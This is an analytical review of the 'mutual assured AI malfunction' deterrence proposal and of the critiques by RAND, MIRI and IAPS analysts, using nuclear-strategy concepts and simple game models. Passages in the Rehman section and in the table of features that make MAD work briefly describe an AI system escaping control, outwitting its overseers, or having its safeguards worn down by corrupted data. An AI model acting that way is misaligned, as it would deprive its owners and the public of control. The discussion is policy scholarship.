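# How deterrence scholars and defense analysts judged mutual assured AI malfunction

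## The proposal and the ideas from deterrence theory it borrows

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing to build advanced artificial intelligence. Under MAIM, a state that tried to become the only one with a vastly superhuman AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each side can destroy the other with nuclear weapons even after absorbing a first strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025.

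Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. None of the three is a deterrence scholar, and much of the criticism came from deterrence scholars. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and treat it as a national security problem. Their strategy also covers nonproliferation, meaning controls that keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, and competitiveness, meaning domestic chip manufacturing and military use of AI. MAIM is the part that deals with rivalry between great powers.

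### The argument in its proponents' terms

The argument begins with a dilemma, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes. A state that builds a superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and it endangers everyone if it loses control. A rival government therefore has grounds to object before it knows which will happen.

In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that a controlled superintelligence might make the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, track mobile missile launchers, or produce a working design for missile defense. Each of these would weaken a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The proponents therefore think that even a nuclear-armed state would feel threatened, because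 its arsenal might no longer protect it.

The proponents expect the change to be fast because of what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. In Hendrycks's illustration, a company with about 200 researchers could run 100,000 copies of an AI that does research as well as the best humans, each at 100 times human speed. Taken literally, that is the labor of ten million people. The illustration leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so it is a poor guide to how fast progress would be. It is meant to explain how a lead of a few months could widen into a gap that no rival can close.

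Much of the proposal depends on that gap. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that such a gap would open. An unsigned commenter on their article, who wrote as one of the proposal's authors, agreed that the United States and China would have less reason to attack if they could be confident of staying close throughout.

If the gap does open, however, the leading state could promise restraint, but its rivals would have little reason to believe it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains why in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the state that holds it, and Delaney finds it hard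 to imagine any earlier promise that would still bind that state. International pressure, the usual means of holding a government to its word, would no longer work. A rival that intends to act therefore has to do so before the leading state gains that advantage.

In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proponents made this point by putting the United States in the weaker position. They wrote that if China were about to build a self-improving superintelligence, the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. They expected Xi Jinping to reason the same way about an American project. They expected the same of Vladimir Putin, since Russia has little chance of winning the race and so has the most to gain from stopping it.

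Hendrycks and colleagues also point to the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell considered whether the United States should use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union before the Soviets could build a bomb, and American officials in the early 1960s drew up plans for action against China's nuclear weapons program. Both episodes are good evidence that serious people contemplate preventive action, but they are much weaker evidence that leaders order it, because neither ended in an attack.

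The proponents argue that sabotage would be easy. Frontier AI development (work on the most capable models) needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centers so large and hot that a state cannot easily bury them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that a powerful state could restrict the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Defending against all of this would take time and money that the racing state would rather spend on the race. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that an attacker could disable the power plant that supplies the data center instead of firing a missile. He also thinks monitoring a project would be easy, because one undisclosed flaw in Slack, the messaging software the companies use, would expose most of what their staff discuss.

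If a bid for AI monopoly threatens rivals with ruin, and those rivals are willing and able to wreck the project, then a government that understands this has little to gain from bidding. The proponents hope that the threat of sabotage alone will be enough to deter such bids. Hendrycks and Khoja's goal is some years of restraint, long enough for states to move to arrangements they can verify.

MAIM's proponents arrive at it partly by rejecting alternatives, including leaving AI developers alone, asking everyone to halt voluntarily, and racing for a monopoly in the manner of the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that nobody could hide such a program today, since satellites would spot the data center and coworkers would notice several hundred missing researchers. He also thought the United States could no longer count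 on a large lead over China. Under a voluntary halt, wary rivals would want a way to catch and stop violators, and the proponents would use the threat of sabotage for this.

### The escalation ladder and the measures meant to keep it steady

The proponents rank the possible attacks by severity on an escalation ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering that spoils a model's training, and then overt cyberattacks on a data center or its power supply. Physical strikes on data centers come next, and wider hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI are at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not advocate such attacks but are describing options that a frightened government would consider. Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless" in his interview.

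David Abecassis analyzed the proposal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he notes that an escalation ladder lets a rival back down after a mild attack, before a severe one arrives, and lets the attacker learn whether the mild attack was enough.

Several measures would make this arrangement less dangerous than improvised sabotage. States would tell each other in advance which AI activities alarm them and how they might respond, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. They would also build data centers far from cities. Hendrycks compared this to "city avoidance", the Cold War idea of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of populations. An attack could disable a power plant that serves only a remote data center without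 cutting power to hospitals and homes, which would make the attack easier for the victim to tolerate.

Transparency would also have to increase. The proponents cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which member states let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, and they suggest AI-assisted inspections of data centers. They also cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Similarly, they argue, states should avoid fortifying their data centers so heavily that no rival could disable them.

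That last measure is hard to square with the nonproliferation part of the strategy. The Center for AI Safety recommends that companies guard model weights (the numerical files that make up a trained AI) like classified intelligence, to keep them from terrorists. Yet Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was not asking companies to secure themselves against state espionage, because he considered that impractical and destabilizing. The proponents therefore want security that stops criminal groups but not foreign intelligence services. That level of security may be possible, because states have far greater resources than gangs, but a company would have to stop improving its defenses at about the right point, and its government would have to let it.

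### A forecast and a recommendation

Proponents use the name MAIM for both a descriptive claim and a normative one. The descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default, because AI projects are vulnerable and rivals have strong reasons to sabotage a dangerous one. On this view, anyone who bids for dominance risks sabotage, whether or not governments have adopted a doctrine. The normative claim is that states should strengthen this condition and keep it stable through the measures just described.

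Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim the proponents meant to defend. The unsigned commenter conceded that the text could have been clearer. The commenter said that MAIM describes fortunate facts about present-day AI, chiefly that it needs huge concentrations of chips that other states can watch and cripple. According to the commenter, the proponents recommend preserving that mutual vulnerability even if the facts change, for example if developers learn to train models on scattered hardware or governments hide their projects underground.

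MAIM's proponents have not always claimed that it already exists. Hendrycks and colleagues present it as the existing default, but in TIME the proponents wrote that "we expect it will become the default regime" as nations wake up to the danger. In an interview of 20 March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later and that he did not claim Chinese officials were talking this way. These statements are consistent if the default consists of capabilities and incentives that governments have yet to notice. But deterrence depends on what leaders believe, and a vulnerability that a government has never considered cannot deter it, so the weaker wording in the interview is easier to defend.

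Delaney's review states the descriptive claim precisely enough to estimate its probability. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur, then breaks the argument into three premises and assigns a probability to each.

- China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- Given that expectation, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
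- Given both, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these estimates gives roughly 25 percent. The numbers are Delaney's own judgment and are not derived from data. Oddly, he defines the middle premise to require successful attacks. The premise would therefore be false if the threat of sabotage persuaded Washington to slow down before anyone attacked, even though that is the result the proponents want. His figure is closer to an estimate of effective sabotage than of effective deterrence.

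Someone who accepted the forecast could still reject the recommendation. Delaney compares a future in which sabotage escalates to nuclear war, one in which the two powers negotiate a long joint slowdown, and one in which China holds back and the United States races alone. The ranking depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would help researchers make AI systems do what people intend, and how one values a future shared with China against one that America dominates. A government that wanted MAIM would put its data centers in remote places and leave them somewhat exposed, while one that preferred to race would harden them and threaten severe retaliation against any saboteur.

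The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the proponents' own organization, quotes its executive director, Varun Krovi, in *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation*. He described the strategy as "a call to action" and urged policymakers to put it into practice.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Most of the terms in the dispute come from nuclear strategy. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, nuclear deterrence theory is the richest body of thought in strategic studies on problems such as mutual vulnerability and escalation, but strategists need to read it with discernment when applying it to AI.

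Deterrence means dissuading a rival from an act it has not yet taken. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. An American president could not have stopped a Soviet missile attack, but he could have destroyed Soviet cities in response, and Soviet leaders knew that. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. Missiles in hardened underground silos are an example, because an enemy planning a surprise attack on them has to expect that many will survive. MAIM relies mainly on denial, since sabotage takes away what the racing state wants. MIRI observes that the top of the escalation ladder, where states attack targets unrelated to AI, crosses into punishment.

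Compellence is the use of threats to make a rival stop or undo something it is already doing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States used a naval blockade and the threat of attack to make the Soviet Union remove missiles it had sent to Cuba. Compellence is generally harder than deterrence, because a government can comply with a deterrent threat by doing nothing but has to back down in public when it is compelled. A MAIM threat is deterrence if the rival has not yet begun the project, but compellence if it demands that the rival shut down a data center in the middle of a training run.

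A threat works only if it is credible, and MIRI divides credibility into capability and will. Charles de Gaulle, the president of France, accepted that American missiles worked but doubted that an American president would have the will to sacrifice New York to save Paris. The threat also needs a red line, a stated or understood point beyond which the threatening state will respond. For nuclear weapons the clearest red line is a nuclear attack, whereas the proponents' main candidate for AI is the start of an intelligence recursion.

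Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after an enemy's first attack. Submarines on patrol provide it, because an enemy who destroys every base on land still faces the missiles at sea. Second-strike forces also support crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. If both sides keep their bombers in the open on a few airfields, each has a reason to attack before the other does. They have much less reason to do so if their missiles are on hidden submarines.

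A state attacks preemptively when it believes an enemy is about to attack, as when it sees the enemy fueling missiles for launch and fires first. A preventive attack aims at a threat that may arise later. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor because it feared that Iraq might one day build weapons there.

The proponents have used these words loosely. The Center for AI Safety wrote of "preventive sabotage", while the article in TIME used "preemptive sabotage" and included a promise of "retaliation" against destabilizing projects. Hendrycks and Khoja later settled on preemption and said that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear program, which is closer to prevention under the definitions above. The choice of word matters because governments and lawyers accept force against an imminent attack far more readily than force against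 a future danger. Calling sabotage preemptive assumes that a rival's research program can be an imminent threat, and much of the later dispute is about whether other governments would see it that way.

### The responses, March 2025 to April 2026

- March 2025: Hendrycks and colleagues published the proposal. They revised the longer, expert version on 14 April.
- 13 March 2025: Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, gave the main critique. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr are political scientists at RAND, an American policy research organization with a long history in nuclear strategy. Separately, Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats.
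- 11 April 2025: Abecassis tested the proposal for MIRI against seven conditions for successful deterrence.
- Between the RAND commentary and September 2025: Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, both of IAPS, compared MAIM with MAD. Wildeford and Delaney drew on the RAND critique.
- 22 September 2025: Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics, among them the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, who had warned that states cannot observe rival AI development well enough. Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety.
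- 24 September 2025: Perry World House, a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND released a collection of commissioned papers by specialists in AI, international relations and national security. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most valuable tasks.
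- 9 December 2025: Delaney published his review of the debate.
- 27 April 2026: David Frelinger joined Mueller in proposing an alternative for RAND. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, seek to deter conflict fueled by AI, without disrupting American technological progress, by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

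## RAND's critique and the comparison with nuclear deterrence

Rehman and colleagues' RAND commentary assesses all of *Superintelligence Strategy* but concentrates on MAIM. The disagreement was not hostile. Hendrycks and colleagues thank Rehman in their acknowledgments, and Mazarr, who returned to the subject in a later essay, calls MAIM "compelling" and says it started a necessary debate. He accepts that a race to superintelligence could frighten great powers into conflict and that they need some strategy for the transition. But he and his colleagues doubt that threats of sabotage would work, and they fear that governments trying to make them work could start a war.

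### How the objections connect

Mazarr's essay restates RAND's chain of objections, which begins with credibility. Without nuclear weapons, he writes, neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. A government that threatens such strikes is therefore threatening either something it cannot do or a nuclear war, and its rival has reason to doubt both. The objection is strongest against the upper rungs of the escalation ladder. A state can hack a data center without firing a missile, so the credibility of a cyberattack threat depends on how many targets matter and how quickly their owners recover.

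A state able to attack would still have to know when to do so. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because AI development has no obvious threshold at which to attack.

A cautious state might wait for firm evidence, but then the rival may finish first. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked can block the strike, which he calls a "veto power" over the other side's strategy. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this weakness, because an American president who recognized a Soviet attack too late to save any land base could still have retaliated from submarines. A MAIM threat stops working once the rival succeeds, which gives a determined rival a reason to hurry and to hide its work.

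The watching state can foresee this too, so it has a reason to attack early and on weak evidence. Mazarr quotes the 2025 commentary, in which he and his colleagues predicted that each side would scrutinize the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and thought the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

These objections are consistent, although they seem to conflict because a threat that nobody believes should not make anyone paranoid. A state that could not end a rival's AI program might still attack it with whatever it had, if its leaders thought that waiting meant ruin. The rival, having dismissed the threat, would be unprepared. Japan similarly attacked the United States in 1941 although some of its own commanders doubted that it could win a long war.

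### First strikes under the two regimes

Mazarr's deeper complaint is that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that the superpowers stayed at peace because neither could gain from striking first. Each kept forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, and neither relied on a constant threat of preemption. He concedes that both governments tried to escape this condition by toying with first-strike weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but he thinks their senior leaders always recognized that large nuclear strikes were futile.

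*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear weapons, supports this reading. It says the threat of mutual destruction led Washington and Moscow to reduce the role of preemption in their war plans.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, expresses why a second strike has this effect. Suppose a leader is considering a nuclear first strike. Let π be the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. The leader is indifferent between striking and waiting when

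πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

so the prize has to be worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike with a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy (π = 0.9) is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 122. The threshold rises to 1,020 at 50 percent and 9,100 at 10 percent. As the enemy's second strike becomes more secure, π falls toward zero and no realistic prize is large enough.

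A small game between states A and B shows the same thing from both sides. Each state has a secure second strike and can either wait or strike. The payoffs are invented, with 0 for the peaceful status quo and −100 for national ruin. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| Under MAD | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
| A strikes | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

A does far better by waiting if B waits, and faces ruin whatever it does if B strikes, so no belief about B's plans would make striking the better move. This is an idealization, because some Cold War planners hoped a first strike would limit the damage to their own country and would have put a smaller loss in the bottom right cell. But a state with missiles at sea comes close to fitting it.

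Under MAIM, B leads in AI and can hold back or bid for dominance, while A watches and can wait or sabotage. In this example, sabotage always works. It destroys B's project, worth 10, and A loses 5 through expenses and minor reprisals. An unopposed bid gains B 50 and ruins A.

| Under MAIM | B holds back | B bids for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, +50 |
| A sabotages | −5, −10 | −5, −10 |

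A's best move now depends on what B does. If B holds back, A should wait. If B bids, A should attack first, because it loses 5 by sabotaging B and 100 by waiting. MAIM's proponents need this to be true, because otherwise nobody would believe the threat. If A can see what B does and attacks only in response to a bid, B holds back, because it gets 0 by holding back and −10 by bidding. On these assumptions, MAIM works as its proponents say.

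The result changes if A cannot see what B is doing and has to act on suspicion. If A puts the probability of a bid at p, it loses 100p on average by waiting and 5 by sabotaging B, so it chooses sabotage once p exceeds 5 percent. B expects sabotage whether or not it makes a bid, so it gains nothing by holding back. In the nuclear game, A's best move is to wait whether or not it knows what B is planning.

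A loss of 5 is probably too low, because it leaves out the danger of a wider war. If A puts the expected loss from an attack at 60, it waits until it is 60 percent sure of a bid. If the expected loss is above 100, A never attacks, and B can bid safely. MAIM therefore needs the expected loss from sabotage to be large enough that nobody attacks on weak evidence, but small enough that rivals still believe the threat. Putting data centers far from cities, as the proponents recommend, would reduce the harm from an attack, but it would also lower the level of suspicion at which attacking seems worthwhile. Better inspections have less of this drawback, because they improve A's estimate of p without reducing the loss from an attack.

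Much of the risk to a state that sabotaged a rival's AI project would come from retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney argue that rivals could deter sabotage itself. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which by their account left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, cite similar statements by American generals as evidence that a vague threat can deter. But those generals hope to deter cyberattacks on American infrastructure. If Washington counted AI data centers as part of that infrastructure, the threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite would give China a reason not to carry out a MAIM attack.

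The unsigned commenter who answered Wildeford and Delaney for the proponents doubted that sabotaging a rival's project would generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours. If so, a sabotaged state could still retaliate in kind under MAIM, but this would be a much weaker threat than a nuclear second strike because it would destroy the attacker's AI project rather than its society. A state that attacked because it was behind in the race would lose little, and Russia would lose almost nothing.

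### Why enforcement has to come first

The two sides disagree partly because they draw the comparison with nuclear deterrence differently. Proponents equate a bid for AI dominance with a nuclear attack and sabotage with the response. Mazarr considers sabotage the first strike because it is the first use of force.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* draws an analogy close to the proponents', with the attainment of AGI in place of the nuclear strike, but its model contains no deterrence. It assumes that the winner of the race dominates everyone else completely, so the loser can never retaliate. Waiting also has no effect on the likelihood of catastrophe in the model's AGI race, whereas in a nuclear standoff it helps to preserve the peace.

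The case for MAIM can start from this gap, because the threat of sabotage would supply the penalty that the race lacks. But if superintelligence gives the winner absolute power, as MAIM's proponents assume, the penalty has to come before the winner succeeds, which rules out a regime modeled on the second strike. If they are wrong and the loser could still retaliate, for instance because its nuclear forces survived, ordinary nuclear deterrence would continue and there would be less need for sabotage.

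The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the proponents cite as a model, limited missile defenses so that each superpower could still retaliate. The proponents' equivalent, leaving data centers exposed, would instead keep a first strike possible. Mueller also drew a different lesson from Cold War history, and he and David Frelinger recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt.

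### Whether MAIM deters or compels

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND commentary called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". They reply that this confuses self-defense with aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the one being coercive, and a rival that threatens its project is trying to preserve a balance of power.

That reply addresses who would be to blame, but whether the threat would work depends more on what the rival has to do to comply. Hendrycks and Khoja also quote RAND's argument that a state's loss from halting AI development would be "essentially the same" as its loss from a MAIM attack, because either way it loses the program. If so, the threat gives the state almost no reason to stop.

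If sabotage in the MAIM game succeeds with probability s, instead of always, B's expected payoff from bidding is 50 − 60s. If holding back leaves B at 0, B holds back only when s is above about 83 percent. If B loses its program even when it holds back, its payoff from holding back is −10, and it bids whenever s is below 100 percent because bidding gives it some chance of winning.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer this objection well by demanding less of rivals. They want states to tie threats to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A state that avoided those methods could keep its AI industry and go on improving its models, so complying would harm it much less than an attack would. They add that MAIM could be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence, because the rival would have to spend money on protecting its project and might choose safer methods.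 The RAND argument is therefore strong against a demand to halt but weaker against a demand to avoid one particular step. It regains much of its strength if the rival believes that everything worth winning depends on that step.

In theory, a demand never to start an intelligence recursion is deterrence, but the start may be hard to identify. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, expects AI systems to speed up AI research smoothly over time. By the time a foreign government objected, the rival's companies would probably already rely on automated methods, and the objection would amount to a demand that they stop using them, which is compellence.

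Other parts of the proposal are compellence from the outset. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which means making a rival do something new. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but can get them only if the threat already works. One way out would be to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which he compares to blackmail and says seems unprecedented. Hendrycks and Khoja's plan to escalate interventions against a rival who ignores every warning is also compellence, since the rival has already begun.

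MAIM is also an unusual kind of denial. Abecassis, drawing on Mazarr's earlier paper *Understanding Deterrence*, notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment. His example is arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion. Those weapons threaten an adversary only if it invades. MAIM denies a rival success by attacking it on its own territory, so the usual reason for considering denial more stable than punishment does not apply.

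Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now regard training AI models as legitimate and launching missiles at data centers as unacceptable. For MAIM to hold, governments would have to reverse those attitudes and treat a frontier training run, or even the construction of a large data center, as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is true, but Hiroshima came between 1930 and MAD, and MAIM's proponents have no guarantee of a comparable demonstration that falls short of the disaster they want to prevent.

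### Companies, open models and systems that act on their own

Rehman wrote the Modern War Institute's essay on the nuclear analogy by himself, and did the research for it while at RAND. The essay is mostly about AI's effect on nuclear weapons, but several of the differences he describes matter for MAIM.

Some of Rehman's objections to the nuclear comparison concern the technology itself. The atomic bomb's effects were immediate and visible to all, and Japan's surrender and a new system of alliances soon followed. Rehman cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy. A country's ability to absorb them often matters more than inventing them first. If superintelligence spread in the same way, its first owner would have a head start but not an instant monopoly on power. Rehman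 does not rule out a sudden "wonder weapon", and he thinks the nuclear analogy would be compelling if one appeared.

Another difference is that private companies lead AI development. The American and Soviet governments isolated the scientists who built their first nuclear weapons, whereas AI companies work outside secure government facilities, and a government may not know what they have achieved. Cold War arms control depended on each side understanding the other's arsenal in detail. That understanding would be hard to reproduce if neither government fully understood its own companies. Rehman also imagines a company that acts for itself in a crisis, by withholding a key technology from the US government or hacking a foreign rival with ties to a state.

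Beijing would direct a MAIM threat at Washington, but the decision to begin a dangerous training run might belong to a company in California. For the threat to work, the American government would have to know about the run and be willing and legally able to stop it. It could acquire these powers, and Rehman notes that Washington has taken control of private industries in wartime. Until it did, Beijing would be threatening a government that couldn't stop the run.

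Rehman thinks private ownership leaves a gap in American deterrence because the United States has not said which companies or computing facilities are off limits. He suggests that it may have to declare some private AI laboratories off limits in a conflict and add the most sensitive ones to its list of critical infrastructure. The proponents of MAIM want foreign governments to see that AI projects are open to disruption, and a government could hardly present a laboratory that way while declaring it off limits.

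Many recent advances, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, draw heavily on models that developers released for anyone to use. Open release weakens the threat of sabotage, because wrecking a data center does not remove a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It also weakens the reason for threatening sabotage, because it helps countries that are behind to keep up, which should make them less afraid of the leader.

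An AI system may pursue goals of its own, which has no nuclear parallel. Rehman points out that a doomsday device, whose accidental detonation was one of the greatest Cold War fears, was a simple object without a will. Nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, but controlling superintelligence would also mean keeping its values and actions aligned with its owner's, and it might outwit the people responsible for it.

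Rehman warns that false data and corrupted signals could wear down the safeguards of a superintelligent system, and he suggests that nuclear powers might agree to put some kinds of tampering off limits. He is writing about AI connected to nuclear forces, but covert sabotage of a training run would use similar methods. The proponents count loss of control among the reasons for sabotaging a rival's project, but if Rehman's worry applies to training, a botched attack could cause it. Neither side has shown how likely this is, and crude sabotage that merely stops a run would not carry the same risk.

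### The missing features of MAD

In their article on mutual sabotage, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation very likely. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to some of these points, and the unsigned commenter to others.

| What makes MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | The proponents' reply |
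|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is a clear red line | Missing: progress comes in small steps, none of which clearly calls for a response | Fully automated AI research is one red line, and talks can refine it |
| The victim can see missiles coming | Missing: developers may hide or scatter projects, and outsiders may misjudge them | Security is poor and frontier data centers are few, so rivals can see enough for now |
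| The victim knows who attacked | Missing: AI could imitate another country's methods | MAIM works without attribution, and missile strikes reveal their source |
| Retaliatory forces survive a first strike | Uncertain: nobody knows what future AI attacks could break | MAIM relies on preemption, so it needs no retaliation |
| Retaliation succeeds | Uncertain: owners could rebuild data centers or move training elsewhere | States can disrupt today's projects, though reliability will need attention later |
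| Owners keep control of their weapons | Uncertain: an AI system might escape | This risk is a further reason for rivals to intervene |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing: no government yet operates on MAIM principles | Security agencies will recognize the stakes, and norms will change |

The proponents are right about some of these rows. Wildeford and Delaney discuss attribution partly in terms of AI systems that attack other countries, whereas MAIM is about sabotaging AI projects, as the commenter pointed out. A state that stops a project by sabotage also does not need forces that can survive a first strike, unless the rival attacks its ability to sabotage.

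Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. This creates a problem for their claim that, if diplomacy fails to make red lines clear, early attacks will signal to a rival that it has crossed one. If engineers mistake a covert attack for a software fault, the attack may slow the project, but the victim won't learn who objected or to what. States that wanted to use the escalation ladder to communicate would have to let the victim know who was responsible, and would then lose the protection from reprisal that secrecy gives them.

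The disagreement over red lines and visibility is about how much clarity deterrence needs, and resolving it depends more on the evidence about warning than on the nuclear comparison. The commenter conceded that several real differences make MAD "a much more stable mutual vulnerability than MAIM", including limited visibility into rival AI projects and uncertainty about whether an attack would work. The commenter thought neither was a serious problem yet, but that states would eventually have to address both.

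Wildeford and Delaney mention in a note a nuclear parallel that fits MAIM better. For countries that aren't officially recognized nuclear powers, the red line is building the bomb, long before anyone uses it. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same comparison when they liken MAIM to American action against Iran. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible futures for AI policy, lists other precedents for a regime based on threats of sabotage, including the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's bomb project and American cyberattacks on North Korea's program. As under MAIM, in each case a state tried to stop a rival from acquiring a dangerous technology. But Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea had at most a small arsenal. China and Russia can destroy American cities, and the precedents, though they show that governments will sabotage weapons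 programs, don't show that they will do so when the target can retaliate on that scale.

### What the proponents answer

Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say that the argument for MAIM rests on the particular features of AI. They find it unhelpful to judge MAIM by MAD's assumptions, such as rational leaders and secure second strikes, and note that MAD itself has survived conditions that strained those assumptions. Hendrycks and colleagues had already noted that MAIM would operate alongside MAD, with nuclear arsenals still in place during any dispute over data centers.

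Hendrycks and Khoja also intend MAIM to last only for some years. The academic paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise concludes that such a regime is likely to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will make AI projects harder to disrupt.

This answer weakens the objection that MAIM fails to copy MAD, but it also makes the comparison somewhat less reassuring. In TIME the proponents wrote that the pursuit of nuclear monopoly "eventually gave way to the stability of MAD" and that AI might follow a similar course. But the American monopoly ended because the Soviet Union built its own bomb, and MAD followed once both countries had forces that could survive an attack. Neither country had stopped the other through sabotage. The closest AI equivalent would be two states with superintelligence, each able to withstand the other. Mazarr's proposal of resilience and parity is closer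 to that history than MAIM is.

The proponents' more important reply is that a government that believes a rival is about to gain complete power over it will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has proposed MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja accept RAND's warning that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early, but they attribute this danger to the race itself. In their view, MAIM's red lines, talks and inspections would give some order to a conflict that was coming anyway. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* partly supports this view, saying that a regime of threatened sabotage may be a default. *Against racing to AGI* finds that both deterrence and an AGI race raise the risk of escalation.

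If the pressure already exists, MAIM can't fairly be blamed for all of it and should be compared with an unregulated race. RAND would then have to argue that MAIM would make the pressure worse, and the small game suggests how it could. Measures that make sabotage easier also make it more tempting, while measures that help each side see what the other is doing reduce mistakes. MAIM's proponents recommend both, so the net effect depends on which measures states adopt. A government that exposed its data centers but refused inspections, for example, would increase the temptation to sabotage without reducing mistakes.

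It is less certain that the pressure already exists. Mazarr writes that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be thinking in these terms so far. Delaney lists policies that would suit someone who prefers a MAIM regime to an American race, including making China more aware of, and more concerned about, the risks of racing to superintelligence. This would mean encouraging some of the fear that MAIM's proponents describe as already present.

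## Would a nuclear-armed state feel threatened enough to attack?

A government is unlikely to risk war with a nuclear power over a research program unless it expects the program's success to be disastrous. MAIM's proponents think the rival would expect to lose its independence. If Beijing or Moscow instead believed that its nuclear weapons would still protect it, American superintelligence would be a serious disadvantage. But states have lived with serious disadvantages before, and a threat to attack over one would not be very convincing.

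### What nuclear weapons would still protect

James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who studies why wars start, thinks nuclear weapons would continue to protect the states that have them. He argues this in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of the Perry World House volume. He uses "AGI" for everything from present systems to superintelligence, so his argument applies to the AI that MAIM's proponents fear.

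Fearon builds on the Cold War deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. Now North Korea can deter an invasion by itself, and Fearon sees no sign that America's far larger arsenal has helped Washington get the Kim regime to give up its weapons program. By this reasoning, the United States still could not safely invade China even if AGI made the American economy many times larger than China's.

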